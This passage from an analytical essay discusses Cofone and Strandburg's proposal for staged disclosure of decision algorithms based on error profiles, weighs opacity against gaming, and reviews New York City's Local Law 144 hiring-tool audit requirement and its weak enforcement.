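The regulator in these tests already has a specific suspicion, but Cofone and Strandburg propose a way to find out where suspicion is justified. They treat a firm that makes important decisions about people as an agent of the public, because the law expects it to decide accurately and without discrimination. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent has different interests from those it acts for and knows more about what it is doing. For example, a lender may save money by building a poor model for a small group of customers, because those customers bear most of the harm from its mistakes.

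Secrecy hides such choices, which is why Cofone and Strandburg distrust firms' warnings about gaming and copying. They also argue that an accurate test is usually hard to game. A charity hiring for commitment to community service could safely announce that it wants five years of volunteering at ten hours a week. If it asked for only ten hours in total, many people would volunteer just to get the job, but that test would be a poor measure of commitment even if it were kept secret.

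The test starts with the algorithm's error profile, the rate of each type of mistake for each group of people. A false positive gives someone a benefit they should not get, such as a loan they will not repay. A false negative refuses someone who deserves it. An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. For example, if an algorithm is wrong 3% of the time for one group and 35% for another, its overall error rate is only about 10% when the second group makes up 22% of the population.

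| Error profile | What it suggests | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors in any group | Sound design | Most details, unless the firm shows an unusual risk of gaming or needs to recover its investment |
| Many errors of both types | Too little effort, unless better decisions would cost too much | Nearly everything, to the public |
| A moderate number, evenly spread | Either a reasonable compromise or too little effort | Whatever applicants cannot game, with more for an overseer if needed |
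| A moderate number, mostly of one type or in one group | A likely conflict of interest | The firm's reasons first, then more detail if they are weak |

It can be reasonable for a system to make one kind of error more often than another. Refusing food aid to a hungry family probably does more harm than giving it to one that could manage, so an aid programme should lean towards false positives. But the balance of errors can also reflect the interests of whoever buys the software. Cofone and Strandburg cite a predictive policing program that raised false alarms more than 99% of the time. They argue that police departments would complain about missed crimes but not about false alarms.

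Disclosure then happens in stages. Every firm publishes its error profile and how its decisions are distributed across groups. Applicants can't use these figures to work out how to raise their scores, nor can rivals use them to copy the model. If the figures look suspicious, the firm has to explain them. If it can't, it has to reveal more, perhaps a general description of the method, the sources of its data, or code with the sensitive parts removed. If publishing the details would seriously increase gaming or discourage innovation, only a regulator, an auditor or a court sees them.

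Nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so Blattner and colleagues had to assume what the 50,000 rejected people would do. A lender can measure its false positives from defaults but can only estimate its false negatives, which are the errors that matter most to applicants. Cofone and Strandburg accept rough estimates and would treat a firm's failure to produce any as grounds for suspicion. They would also compare decisions across groups, which a lender can count without knowing who would have repaid.

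They also look for inconsistency. They suggest that a firm that already tolerates many false positives should worry less about gaming, which only adds more of them. This seems too quick, because a lender may approve many people who later default simply because it can't identify them in advance, and it would still lose money if gaming added to their number. Gaming can also do harm when an algorithm is already inaccurate, contrary to their claim, because applicants can still waste time and money on it.

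### Does opacity protect accuracy?

People who defend opacity on grounds of accuracy make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first, made by the Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, is that the complexity that can make an algorithm a black box also lets it solve very hard problems. In the credit records, boosted trees beat a linear formula with the same variables by only two percentage points, which gives this argument modest support. The argument justifies letting lenders use complex models, but it doesn't justify exempting those models from inspection. The Center itself says that black-box algorithms should not escape oversight.

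The other argument is that secrecy protects a model from gaming. The Kenyan experiment supports keeping a model's exact weights from applicants, since the people assessed gamed the rule once they could see it, which made payments less accurate. But gaming is a poor reason to keep the weights from a regulator, which has no motive to game a credit model.

Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret algorithm is sometimes best, even though people could game it, because a better one would be too expensive. But they reject leaving that judgement to the firm. Their position is stronger for information that applicants cannot use to game the model, such as error rates, than for the model's weights. Disclosure only to a regulator also denies borrowers the benefits they could get from seeing the model themselves, and it depends entirely on the regulator doing its job.

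### New York City's hiring law

New York City already requires employers to do something like the first stage of this scheme. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers may use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates who live in the city about the tools at least ten business days before using them. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

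The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The employer has to publish the result, but the law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer with a bad result may keep using the tool.

The law also does not require error rates, which are half of what Cofone and Strandburg want to see. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 30 of each are qualified. A tool that picks the 30 qualified men and 30 women at random has a perfect impact ratio of 1. But on average, 21 of the women it picks are unqualified, and it rejects 21 who are qualified. According to Gerchick and colleagues (2025), even some auditors who have done these audits argue that the audits do not fully evaluate a hiring tool.

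Few employers seem to publish their audit results. About two months after enforcement began, the Cybersecurity Law Report could find results from only five companies, as Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law*. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten firms. It is hard to say how many of the others broke the law. Some may not hire in the city, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so employers have room to decide that theirs do not qualify.

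In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law in its first two years, and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 32 companies may not be typical, so the violation rate could be higher or lower elsewhere, but the gap suggests that the department's checks missed many possible violations.

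Complaints did not make up for this. Employsome, a website for employers, reports problems with 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools. Many applicants would not have known to call. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. An employer that ignores the law completely is therefore harder to catch than one that posts a flawed audit.

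Fear of gaming is a weak explanation for why so few audits appear, because an applicant learns nothing useful from an impact ratio. Trade secrecy is equally weak. This fits the suspicion that firms often resist disclosure for other reasons. One may be legal risk, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim. But some employers may not know about the law, or may have concluded in good faith that it doesn't apply to them.

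The published results are also skewed because employers can choose not to post an audit. Employers whose tools do badly have the most to lose by posting one, so the audits that appear online probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. An average of the published ratios would mainly reflect employers whose tools do well.

The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Illinois, by contrast, began requiring notice of AI in employment decisions and prohibiting its discriminatory use in January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An Illinois employer therefore cannot comply just by publishing a bad result.

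The city could make violations easier to find by requiring every employer that screens candidates with software to register the software with the department, even if the employer believes it is exempt. The department could then compare the register with the published audits and ask for the missing ones, without waiting for a complaint from an applicant who may never have heard of the tool.
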